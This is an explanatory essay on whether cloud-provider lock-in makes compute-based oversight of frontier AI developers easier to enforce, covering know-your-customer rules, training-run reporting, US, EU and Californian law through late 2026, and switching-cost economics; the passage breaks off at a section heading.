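# Does cloud lock-in make compute-based oversight of AI developers easier to enforce?

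## How a cloud provider could help oversee AI developers

Compute-based oversight is a set of proposals for supervising developers of the most capable AI systems through the computing power they use. This power, called "compute", comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Many developers rent it from a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The proposals would legally require providers to check who their customers are, report very large training runs, and track how much compute each customer uses. These duties might be easier to enforce because a few companies hold most of the cloud market and because most customers rarely change providers. It is not obvious that the second feature helps beyond what the first already does.

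### Training on rented chips

The AI models at issue are programs with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer repeatedly runs enormous amounts of text through it, measures how wrong its predictions are, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer spreads this work across thousands of chips, together called a cluster, which must constantly exchange results over very fast links.

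The start-up Arcee AI trained a fairly small recent example, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text, according to the model card. The run took 33 days, according to the news site The Decoder. That is about 1.6 million chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed about 185 years, even if the model had fitted into its memory. The Decoder also puts the price at roughly $20 million, but Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputers, says that sum covered four models over six months, including salaries and data.

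Larger developers have rented far more computing power. According to Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI*, OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer with more than 10,000 of the most advanced chips of the time, which Microsoft had built near Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use.

Chips are scarce and the developer wants thousands of them in one connected block, so it usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales team, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The provider then sets the machines aside and keeps them powered, cooled and connected. The developer brings its own software and data, which the provider does not normally look at. The provider bills by the chip-hour, so it has a record of who used how many chips, of what type, and for how long.

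### Why a regulator might want a second source

Governments that set rules for large training runs mostly depend on developers to report what they have trained. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure was accurate, or that a developer had reported every run it should have.

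Public disclosure is not a reliable substitute for a cloud provider's help, because developers choose what to publish. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure across model releases, treats the amount of training compute and the compute provider's name as separate items that a developer may or may not reveal.

Under self-reporting, a developer may leave out a run or understate its size, and the authority may not know that the developer exists. The cloud provider's billing records could help the authority detect all three problems, and the provider has its own reason to count correctly because its pay depends on the count. A developer that wanted to hide a run would have to deceive the provider or enlist its help.

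Working through cloud providers could also make oversight more efficient. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) notes that one provider typically serves several AI companies, and that the few customers who matter can already be identified by how much computing they use. An authority could leave almost all other cloud customers alone. The model is banking, where banks must by law identify their clients and report suspicious transactions, though there are far fewer providers able to host a frontier training run than there are banks.

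All this assumes that the provider and developer are separate companies with separate interests. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this is often not the case. Some developers run their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to their provider, which gives both sides a reason to collude on false reports.

### Where the proposal came from

Microsoft made an early proposal for cloud providers to help oversee AI developers in *Governing AI*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had asked the US Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft backed the idea and argued that licensing could work only if it also covered the data centres the models ran on. Data centre operators would need their own licences, and developers would have to "know the cloud" on which their models ran. In sensitive cases, the operator would also have to know the customers using the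 model. Microsoft suggested, as one possible approach, that operators report to a regulator any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in its licensing proposal because it sells the service that would be licensed. Still, the paper's argument does not rely on customers being locked in. Microsoft said developers would be able to choose among several licensed vendors, or build their own cloud if they met the same standards.

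In October 2023, Egan and Heim developed the banking comparison into a detailed scheme. It addressed a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese firms from buying the best American chips but not from renting them remotely. They argued that renting is easier to control than selling, because nobody can recall an exported chip, whereas a provider can shut off a customer's access at any moment.

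The proposed scheme applies only to customers above a compute threshold, measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP) and set to cover a handful of frontier developers. The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately control the company or hold at least a quarter of it. It would also ask for a general description of what the compute is for, and check the answers against government registries. It would report customers who match a high-risk profile, for instance because the source of their money is unclear. If the total compute a customer will use is uncertain, the provider would count chip-hours as they accumulate and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

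That same month, President Biden adopted a narrower version, aimed at foreign customers, in Executive Order 14110. The White House revoked the order in January 2025, but people have continued to discuss the idea.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues gave the idea its most widely used form by dividing the provider's contribution into four roles.

As a *securer*, the provider protects the systems on its premises. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies the weights has the model. The provider can make theft harder with locks, guards, and firewalls, and by keeping each customer's machines separate.

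As a *record keeper*, the provider stores information about customers and their usage. If a model later causes serious harm and nobody admits to making it, investigators could use the records to trace it to a company. This role is mostly passive, and providers already do much of it for billing.

A *verifier* goes further and checks the customer's claims. Suppose a developer says it used its chips to train several small models, none of them large enough to need reporting. The provider can compare that claim with the pattern of chip use and flag a mismatch, though there are technical limits to how much it can check without reading the customer's code.

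As an *enforcer*, the provider withholds compute. It might refuse to start a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account as highly feasible, since providers already do it, but judged it impossible at the time to identify and stop a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

Later writers have tried to extend the same roles from training models to running them. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that this is harder because a training customer is large, identifiable and committed for weeks, while a running model answers a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. The paper also relays an objection by a writer named Alexander that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a few clouds partly obsolete. The objection is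 strong for the use of models but weaker for training, because somebody still had to find the compute to train the open model.

### The three duties

Three legal duties could put these roles into practice.

A **know-your-customer rule** requires a provider to verify who its customers are and who controls them. Some authors define the term more broadly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, also includes logging all use and refusing large amounts of compute to unverified customers. The narrower definition is more useful because a provider can know exactly who a customer is without knowing what the customer is doing.

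**Training-run reporting** is a duty to tell an authority when someone trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. The law can place this duty on the developer, the provider or both. If both report, the authority can compare their figures. Heim and colleagues distinguish reporting from record keeping, since a provider may keep records for years and hand them over only under a warrant.

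**Compute monitoring** is continuing observation of how much compute a customer uses and for what type of work. The basic sum is simple. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives it, following Heim and colleagues, as

compute = peak speed per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of activity × number of chips.

Running 10,000 chips for 90 days at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second each would take about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold for the EU's extra duties on the largest models. The 2026 paper proposes that providers send such totals for each customer to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor twice a year. It adds that providers would probably need to share information, because a customer could split its work among several of them.

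### Few suppliers is not the same as costly exit

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep customers with a supplier they would otherwise leave. A switching cost is anything the customer loses or pays by moving, beyond any difference in price or quality, such as fees for taking data out, engineers' time spent rewriting software, or a minimum spend already promised under contract. Concentration and lock-in often occur together, but either can exist without the other.

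| | Costly exit | Cheap exit |
|---|---|---|
| **Few suppliers** | Smartphone systems: two dominate, and changing means replacing apps and moving years of photos and messages | Two petrol stations in a small town: a driver can use the other one next time |
| **Many suppliers** | Rented flats in a big city: thousands of landlords, but moving takes a deposit, a van and several weekends | Cafés in a city centre: dozens, and a customer can try a new one every morning |

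Much of the case for oversight through the cloud rests on the top row of the table and says nothing about the columns. Heim and colleagues' answer to evasion is a good example. Suppose the threshold sits just above the largest existing training run, and the next generation of models needs ten times as much compute. A developer who wanted to stay under the threshold at every provider would have to split the run among more than ten of them, and there may not be ten with enough chips to spare. This is an argument about the number of suppliers. It would hold just as well if customers could move overnight. (It also weakens quickly for smaller runs: a developer who needs only one and a half times the threshold can hide behind two providers.)

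They left the question of lock-in open and called for research on how readily companies would move to avoid oversight. Their main worry was that business would move to countries with laxer rules.

The distinction between lock-in and concentration matters in practice because governments and providers can change one without changing the other. In February 2024 Microsoft pledged to let AI developers export their data and switch to another cloud, and to follow laws limiting the fees for doing so, the trade publication Redmond Channel Partner (2024) reported. Cheaper switching does not by itself add suppliers. Measures to loosen lock-in would weaken oversight if lock-in helps it, but not if only concentration does.

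The question is whether the three duties are easier to enforce when leaving a cloud provider is slow and expensive, if the number of providers stays the same. Suppose two countries have the same five providers and the same rules, but a developer can move its work in a week in the first country, while moving takes most of a year and a good deal of money in the second. If lock-in makes enforcement easier, fewer violations should escape the authorities in the second country for the same effort on their part.

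If all five providers apply the rules equally well, lock-in probably doesn't make identity checks easier to enforce, because a customer who switches providers faces the same check again. Lock-in can only matter if a customer could gain by leaving, for example by moving to a provider that checks carelessly.

Lock-in might also deter developers from splitting a training run between providers to stay under a compute threshold, at least until providers pool their usage figures. Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own services and are not combined across the market. Under Egan and Heim's warning system, a developer could use 70% of the threshold at one provider, move the partly trained model to a second, and use another 70% there. Each provider would see the 50% warning but not the 80% one, even though the total was 140% of the threshold.

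The larger gain lies in leaving the supervised market altogether, and there are three main ways to do it.

When a developer trains on its own hardware, it is its own provider, so there is no independent provider to observe the training. Heim and colleagues would still extend providers' duties to this in-house compute, and they suggest inspections and whistleblower protection to make up for the lack of an outside observer.

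An AI developer can go to a smaller provider. Arcee's compute partner, for example, was a start-up called Prime Intellect. The duties could apply to smaller providers too, but Egan and Heim expected their scheme to impose a light burden partly because they had in mind companies like Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have staff and money to spare for compliance.

A developer can also try decentralized training, which spreads a single run over machines in many places connected over the ordinary internet. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large system required chips in one physical location. To the extent that this stops being true, a developer may no longer need a single provider that can see the whole run.

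## What the law asks of cloud providers

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law requires a cloud provider to tell the authorities when a customer trains a very large model. Laws with compute thresholds mostly impose duties on developers. The American rules that require data centres to check their customers are export controls, meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies and a few others. Two broader attempts to regulate cloud providers, a federal proposal and a Californian bill, never took effect.

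### Thresholds that bind developers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and their safety test results. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips that peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that speed.

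The order covered cloud providers mainly as owners of hardware. Anyone who acquired, built or held a cluster in one data centre, with very fast internal links and the capacity for 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 of the same chips), had to report its location and total computing power. The government could learn from these reports where the largest clusters were, but not who was renting them.

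The order required Commerce to write a separate rule on foreign customers who rent compute. Until the department settled on its own definition, a foreign customer's run would count only if it passed 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of that size in a single data centre. A developer who used 50,000 chips for twice as long, or spread the run over several smaller sites, would have fallen outside the definition.

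The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act calls the company with these duties the "provider", which is easy to misread: it means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not the one that rents out the chips. A cloud company has these duties only for its own models. The developer must also document how much compute it used, and the Commission can demand that documentation. (Separate EU rules do bind cloud providers, to make switching cheaper.)

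California came closest to putting a cloud provider's duty into law. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have applied to operators of large computing clusters whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to find out who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the compute for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. These duties would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

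Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their use, and did not single out the cluster clause. The law he signed a year later, Senate Bill 53, has the same 10^26 threshold but no such clause. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents and requires the larger ones to publish their safety plans.

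### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The most detailed American attempt to regulate cloud providers is a draft rule of January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), the draft implements two executive orders. The customer checks come from a 2021 order on hackers' use of American cloud services, and the reports on training runs come from Executive Order 14110.

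The proposal seems to be dormant. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as "proposed" in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), and no final rule or notice of withdrawal appears to have followed. Trump signed the 2021 order at the end of his first term, but Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, so Commerce would probably need a new legal basis for the training reports.

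The customer checks would apply to any US company that rents out processing, storage or networks, and would cover free trials. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and the names of its beneficial owners. It would have to verify these, and decide in advance when to refuse or close an account it could not verify. Accounts would be exempt if the customer and all its owners were American. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, these checks have no compute threshold, so they would apply even to a foreign student renting one small virtual server.

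The proposal also covers foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy American cloud services and sell them on. US providers would have to make sure each reseller ran equivalent checks, and would have 30 days to drop any reseller they knew had not fixed its failings. This would make it harder for customers to use the same chips through a more careless seller. The proposal would not cover foreign cloud companies that own their chips.

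Providers would have to file a training report within 15 days of knowing that a foreign customer's deal could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks. As in export-control rules, "knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by refusing to look. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the precautions against theft of the weights. Commerce left the exact size of a reportable model to a later notice.

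In one of the proposal's worked examples, an American cloud provider invests in a foreign AI firm and pays part of the investment in credits for its own cloud. If the provider has reason to believe that the firm will use the credits to train a model of the relevant kind, it would have to file a report. It would then be reporting on a company it partly owns, the conflict of interest that worried Heim and colleagues.

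The proposal has weaker safeguards against customers who move between providers. Each provider would have to explain how it stops foreigners who failed verification from opening new accounts, but it would not have to warn its competitors. It would generally have to withhold customer records from third parties, though it could share information about threats. Under an alternative in AGORA's copy of the text, a provider with an approved programme against abuse could be exempt from the customer checks, and joining a consortium that pools data would count in its favour. The pooling is meant to catch hackers, and the proposal does not extend it to adding up one customer's compute across several clouds. An exempt provider would still have to report training runs.

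### Export rules on rented chips

Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy, and this gap stayed open for three more years. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had issued an opinion in January 2009 that export regulations did not cover cloud computing, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Commerce was stricter about purchases. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even if it is in another country.

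A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of the gap. The agency's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives its purpose as preventing companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

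The new rule controls chips rather than cloud services themselves. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. China is the most important of these countries. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

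"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. If that many H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, they would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. The export rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the laws on frontier developers do, but only to those from certain countries.

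Suppose a Japanese data centre company orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company based in Beijing. The seller needs a licence if it knows this. If the data centre takes on the Beijing customer only after the chips arrive, the change of use can require a licence, even if the chips' holder by then had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

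In practice, the law sets a narrow know-your-customer rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the requirement that data centres and exporters "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct and indirect ownership. The rule does not require anyone to report what the customer trains.

The rule partly prevents a customer from splitting its work. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still try to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, none of which would exceed the limit alone. Moving or splitting work would then help it evade the rule, and lock-in could make that harder.

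The same rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers would divert them. The requirements don't apply to qualifying companies with American headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. This exclusion gives the large American cloud providers an advantage over local competitors and could concentrate the market for rented chips in those countries.

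An earlier rule from January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also includes a customer check. It lets exporters seek permission, case by case, to sell certain chips to China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by a hardware services company, identifies them as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. One condition is that the recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The company receiving the chips is therefore responsible for the checks, and it may be in China, where American officials would struggle to inspect it.

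Congress has considered going further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, Introl reports. The bill would let the Commerce Department apply export controls directly to remote access, rather than through the sale of the chips. In June 2026, Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce (news agency IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

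### The White House accord and the new bills

The US measures of late 2026 that cover frontier AI in general focus on developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and several companies signed in September, is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters listed the six companies involved as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The list does not include Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers. It does include Google, but the commitments reported so far concern internal safety and auditing, not checks on cloud customers.

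Hashim and colleagues compare three bills in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

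Their comparison mentions no duty on cloud providers in any of the three, but a short news article could easily leave out a minor clause. The SAFE AI Act has the most obvious room for such a duty, because it would let the regulator require companies to keep to limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of the main inputs, and a regulator enforcing a limit on it would want a measurement from someone other than the developer.

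None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both chambers by then, including the Remote Access Security Act.

### Who is bound

The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026. Legal texts can establish who has a duty, but checking whether anyone carries it out would require records of filings, inspections and penalties. Johnson mentions reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed may have ended up in China, years after the export controls began. The duty itself is sometimes disputed. Morrison Foerster call the agency's account of which earlier rentals were lawful "contestable".

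| Instrument | Status | Who must act | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | Revoked January 2025 | Developers; owners of large clusters | Training above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for mainly biological data); clusters of 10^20 FLOP per second | None in the order itself |
| Commerce proposal, customer checks | Proposed January 2024, apparently dormant | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Any foreign customer or owner | Civil: $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
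| Commerce proposal, training reports | Same | Same | Foreign customer's deal could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks; exact size left to a later notice | Same |
| California SB 1047, cluster clause | Vetoed September 2024 | Cluster operators | Customer uses enough compute for a model above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones; $10 million cap on related violations |
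| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers | Training above 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Applicable since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Developers | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| US rule on chip sales to China | In force since January 2026 | Exporters; recipients must check remote users | Licence to sell certain chips to China | Export-control penalties, as in the next row |
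| US remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres | Over 12 million units of processing performance for companies from embargoed countries or Macau | Civil: $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Those giving remote access, if Commerce requires a licence | Foreign remote access to controlled chips | Would come under export-control law |
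| Cloud Security Act | Introduced June 2026 | Nobody; reports are voluntary | Suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | None for not reporting |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Signatory companies | Signing | None reported |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Two bills and a discussion draft | Developers | Advanced or frontier models | Government could block a model; SAFE AI adds liability |

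A developer covered by the Californian or European law keeps the same duties when it changes cloud provider. Neither law requires providers to report on the developer, so it has no such report to avoid by switching. Lock-in can therefore do little to help enforce these laws as they stand. It would matter more if lawmakers revived something like the 2024 proposal.

### Would checks drive customers abroad?

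Companies and policy groups had until 29 April 2024 to comment on that proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of a cloud product had no "coherent and rational scope" and that the department gave too little guidance on what an adequate check would be. ITIF, a Washington think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the scheme could divert resources from work that stops attacks. ITIF also doubted that identity checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that had used valid accounts.

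These are good objections to checking every foreign customer to catch hackers, but they are weaker objections to checking large training runs. A hacker may need only one cheap server and a stolen password, while a large training run takes thousands of chips, which are much harder to rent unnoticed.

The objection that foreign customers would avoid the checks by moving to non-American clouds depends on how locked in those customers are. Under the proposal, before banning or restricting particular foreign customers, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consider whether this put US providers at a "significant competitive disadvantage". The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* also raises the effect on US providers in the global market, since they would have to treat foreign customers differently from American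 ones. The checks never took effect, so any estimate of how many customers would leave is still a guess.

Supporters of oversight can point out that Egan and Heim's scheme and California's cluster clause set thresholds so high that almost every customer could have carried on as before. The identity checks in the 2024 proposal had no threshold, so this argument does not apply to them. Even with a high threshold, the customers affected would be the largest, and each could take a great deal of business elsewhere.

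A customer may be able to evade the rules without changing providers. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that, because American customers were exempt, a foreign customer could sign up through an American front man or invent an American identity. High switching costs do not prevent this. The institute was more hopeful about the proposed consortium of providers, and thought that providers in allied countries might one day join it, which would leave evasive customers with fewer alternatives.

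The November 2026 rule addresses moves abroad differently, because its duties depend on which chips are used. If a Chinese company leaves an American cloud for a Malaysian one, the rule still applies if the new provider uses chips under US export control. The small number of chip designers helps enforcement in this case, regardless of the cost of leaving a cloud. But the rule does not apply to an American or European developer that moves to a foreign cloud. If a future law required only American providers to report training runs, such a developer could avoid the report by moving, and the cost of moving might be the main deterrent.

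## What economic theory predicts about customers and providers

Whether switching costs would keep a developer under a rule depends on how they compare with the burden of the rule, and on whether the developer has already settled with a provider. Economists have studied switching costs since the 1980s, mostly for their effect on prices. They were thinking of banks, airlines and printer makers, but their reasoning also applies to rented chips. It suggests that lock-in helps oversight less than one might expect. Lock-in can even hinder oversight, because a provider that earns more from a locked-in customer has more to lose by reporting or dropping that customer.

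### Cheap at first, expensive later

A customer faces switching costs when it has made investments in one seller that it would have to repeat with another, as Paul Klemperer explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005). An AI developer makes such investments when its engineers learn one cloud provider's tools, tune training software to that provider's network and store data there.

The basic model of switching costs, which Farrell and Klemperer (2006) set out in *Coordination and Lock-In*, has two identical sellers, one buyer and two periods. The sellers cannot commit in advance to a second-period price. In the second period, the seller without the buyer will charge no less than its own cost, c₂, and switching to it would cost the buyer s. The current seller can therefore charge just under c₂ + s and keep the buyer. Both sellers expect this, so they compete for the buyer in the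 first period until the price falls to c₁ − s, which is below their first-period cost, c₁.

Suppose a cluster costs either of two clouds $20 million a year to run, and moving between them costs a developer $5 million. The developer pays $15 million in the first year and almost $25 million in the second. Its total bill is $40 million, the same as it would be without switching costs.

Real sellers seldom return the whole gain to customers in this way. Farrell and Klemperer argue that switching costs usually raise prices and profits, partly because each seller would rather profit from its existing customers than compete for its rivals'. Cabral later identified conditions under which switching costs make a market more competitive, such as when these costs are low and sellers care a lot about future profits. Even so, preserving lock-in for the sake of oversight would probably make compute more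 expensive.

Lock-in is also a matter of degree. Greenstein (1993), as summarised by Farrell and Klemperer, allowed for other reasons to prefer a vendor and still found that US federal agencies buying mainframe computers tended to return to the one they already had. Kim and colleagues (2003) estimated that switching banks in Norway cost about 4% of the customer's loan. Studies like these assume that customers do not look ahead, which poorly describes a company planning a $100 million training run.

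The effect of switching costs also depends on their type. A developer that has already learned to use two clouds can move between them without learning either again, but it would have to pay to transfer its data each time. A minimum-spend commitment binds it only until the contract ends.

### When a developer would leave

A simple inequality applies this theory to oversight. A developer stays with its provider if

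b ≤ s + q + pF.

Here b is the burden of oversight that the developer could escape by moving: staff time, delay, the risk that its secrets leak, and whatever it would lose if the authority objected to the run. The switching cost is s, and q is the value the developer would lose by using the next-best provider's hardware, which may include older chips or a slower network. The chance that an authority penalises the developer for leaving to avoid the rule is p, and F is the size of the penalty.

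In an invented example of a single training run, the burden is $4 million, moving costs $5 million, and the next-best provider is worse by $1 million. Leaving is legal, so pF is zero. An existing customer stays because leaving would cost it $6 million to avoid a $4 million burden. A new customer has nothing to move, so s is zero, and its start-up costs are roughly the same with any provider. It goes elsewhere, accepting a provider that is $1 million worse to avoid the $4 million burden. Lock-in therefore retains only developers who are already customers.

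Even they may not stay for long, because a developer pays the switching cost once but bears the burden with every training run. In this example, the burden adds up to $8 million over two runs. Leaving costs $5 million for the move and $1 million per run in lost quality, or $7 million, so lock-in holds the developer for only one run.

A penalty does not have this weakness. If the law forbade moving to avoid the rule, and a developer that did so faced a 10% chance of a $40 million fine, pF would be $4 million. The new customer would then stay too, since 4 is below 1 + 4. But the authority would have to find out about the move and have jurisdiction over a developer that might by then have all its computing abroad.

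The burden also varies widely among developers. For a company with nothing to hide, reporting a run is mostly paperwork, and the company would probably comply even if moving were free. A company that expects the authority to stop its project might lose $200 million by staying, so $5 million in moving costs would not keep it from leaving. Lock-in makes a difference only for developers between these extremes. It does least to keep those with the largest burden, who are probably the ones the authority would worry about most.

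In the basic model, the current provider has already raised its price to take advantage of the switching cost, whereas the example so far has assumed that both providers charge the same. Suppose the current provider charges $3 million more than its rival. Staying would then cost the developer $7 million (the $4 million burden plus the extra charge) and leaving would cost it $6 million, so it would leave. The provider would rather cut its price by a little over $1 million than lose the customer. The developer may therefore still stay, but the provider bears part of the burden of the rule.

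This works only if the provider knows how much its customer minds oversight. A developer with something to hide is unlikely to tell the provider that it minds, and may switch providers instead.

A developer that sees the rule coming can also start with another provider or make its software easy to move. Suppose spending $1 million upfront would cut its later switching cost from $5 million to $1 million. If the rule arrives, the developer can leave for $2 million in total instead of bearing the rule's $4 million cost, which saves $2 million. The precaution is worth taking if the developer thinks the rule is more likely than not.

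Large customers have other reasons to switch providers. Farrell and Klemperer describe buyers who switch to create a second source of supply and so improve their bargaining position. *CCP Response to the CMA Cloud Services Market Investigation* (Ennis and Evans, 2024), a submission to the UK's competition authority, argues that sophisticated cloud customers are likely to test before signing up whether they can move their applications. The companies that train the largest AI models are among the most sophisticated cloud customers.

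Even a developer that foresees lock-in may accept it for a good introductory price. In the example, a new customer would choose the supervised provider if it offered a discount of slightly more than $3 million. A start-up short of cash might welcome such an offer.

This analysis assumes that the next provider is outside the rule. If the rule binds every provider equally, b is zero, and both new and existing customers stay even if switching costs nothing. If the next provider applies the rule half as strictly, b is $2 million, which is still enough to make the new customer leave, but not the existing one. Closing the gap between providers therefore keeps existing customers from leaving, as lock-in does, and keeps new customers from leaving too.

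Lock-in could still help while a rule is spreading between countries. If the United States adopted a reporting duty a year before its allies, switching costs might keep most existing customers with their current providers until the allies adopted it too. Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on several countries adopting it.

The same switching cost also keeps developers at careless providers, because lock-in favours whichever provider a developer already uses when a rule takes effect. Suppose a government offers better terms, worth $4 million, to developers who train on approved clouds. A developer on an unapproved cloud would turn the offer down if switching cost $5 million.

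### Room for a careless newcomer

Farrell and Klemperer find that switching costs make entry easy for a small newcomer that relies on customers who don't have a provider yet, and hard for a large one that has to win customers from its rivals. The large newcomer must compensate each of those customers for the trouble of moving. The small one can undercut an established seller that charges everyone the same price, because that seller tends to keep its price high to profit from customers who won't leave. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat cat" effect.

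In the running example, a provider outside the rule could charge a new developer up to $3 million more per run than a supervised provider would, because it spares the developer a $4 million burden and its service is worth only $1 million less. To attract an existing customer, it would have to charge $2 million less than the supervised provider. Suppose it needs $30 million a year above normal prices to get started. Four new developers, each doing one run a year, would bring in at most $12 million, and the business would fail. Twelve would bring in up to $36 million, which could be enough.

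In a mature market with few new customers, lock-in could keep careless providers from getting started, even if supervised providers did nothing to stop them. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument that lock-in helps oversight. But it depends on slow growth, and the market for AI computing has been growing very fast. A developer that needs a much larger cluster for its next model also has to shop around again, even if some of its data and software stay where they are.

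The fat cat effect may be weaker for large training runs, because each developer negotiates its own price. An established provider can offer a new customer a low price without offering it to existing customers, which makes it harder for new providers to compete for new customers.

### Why a provider would check its customers

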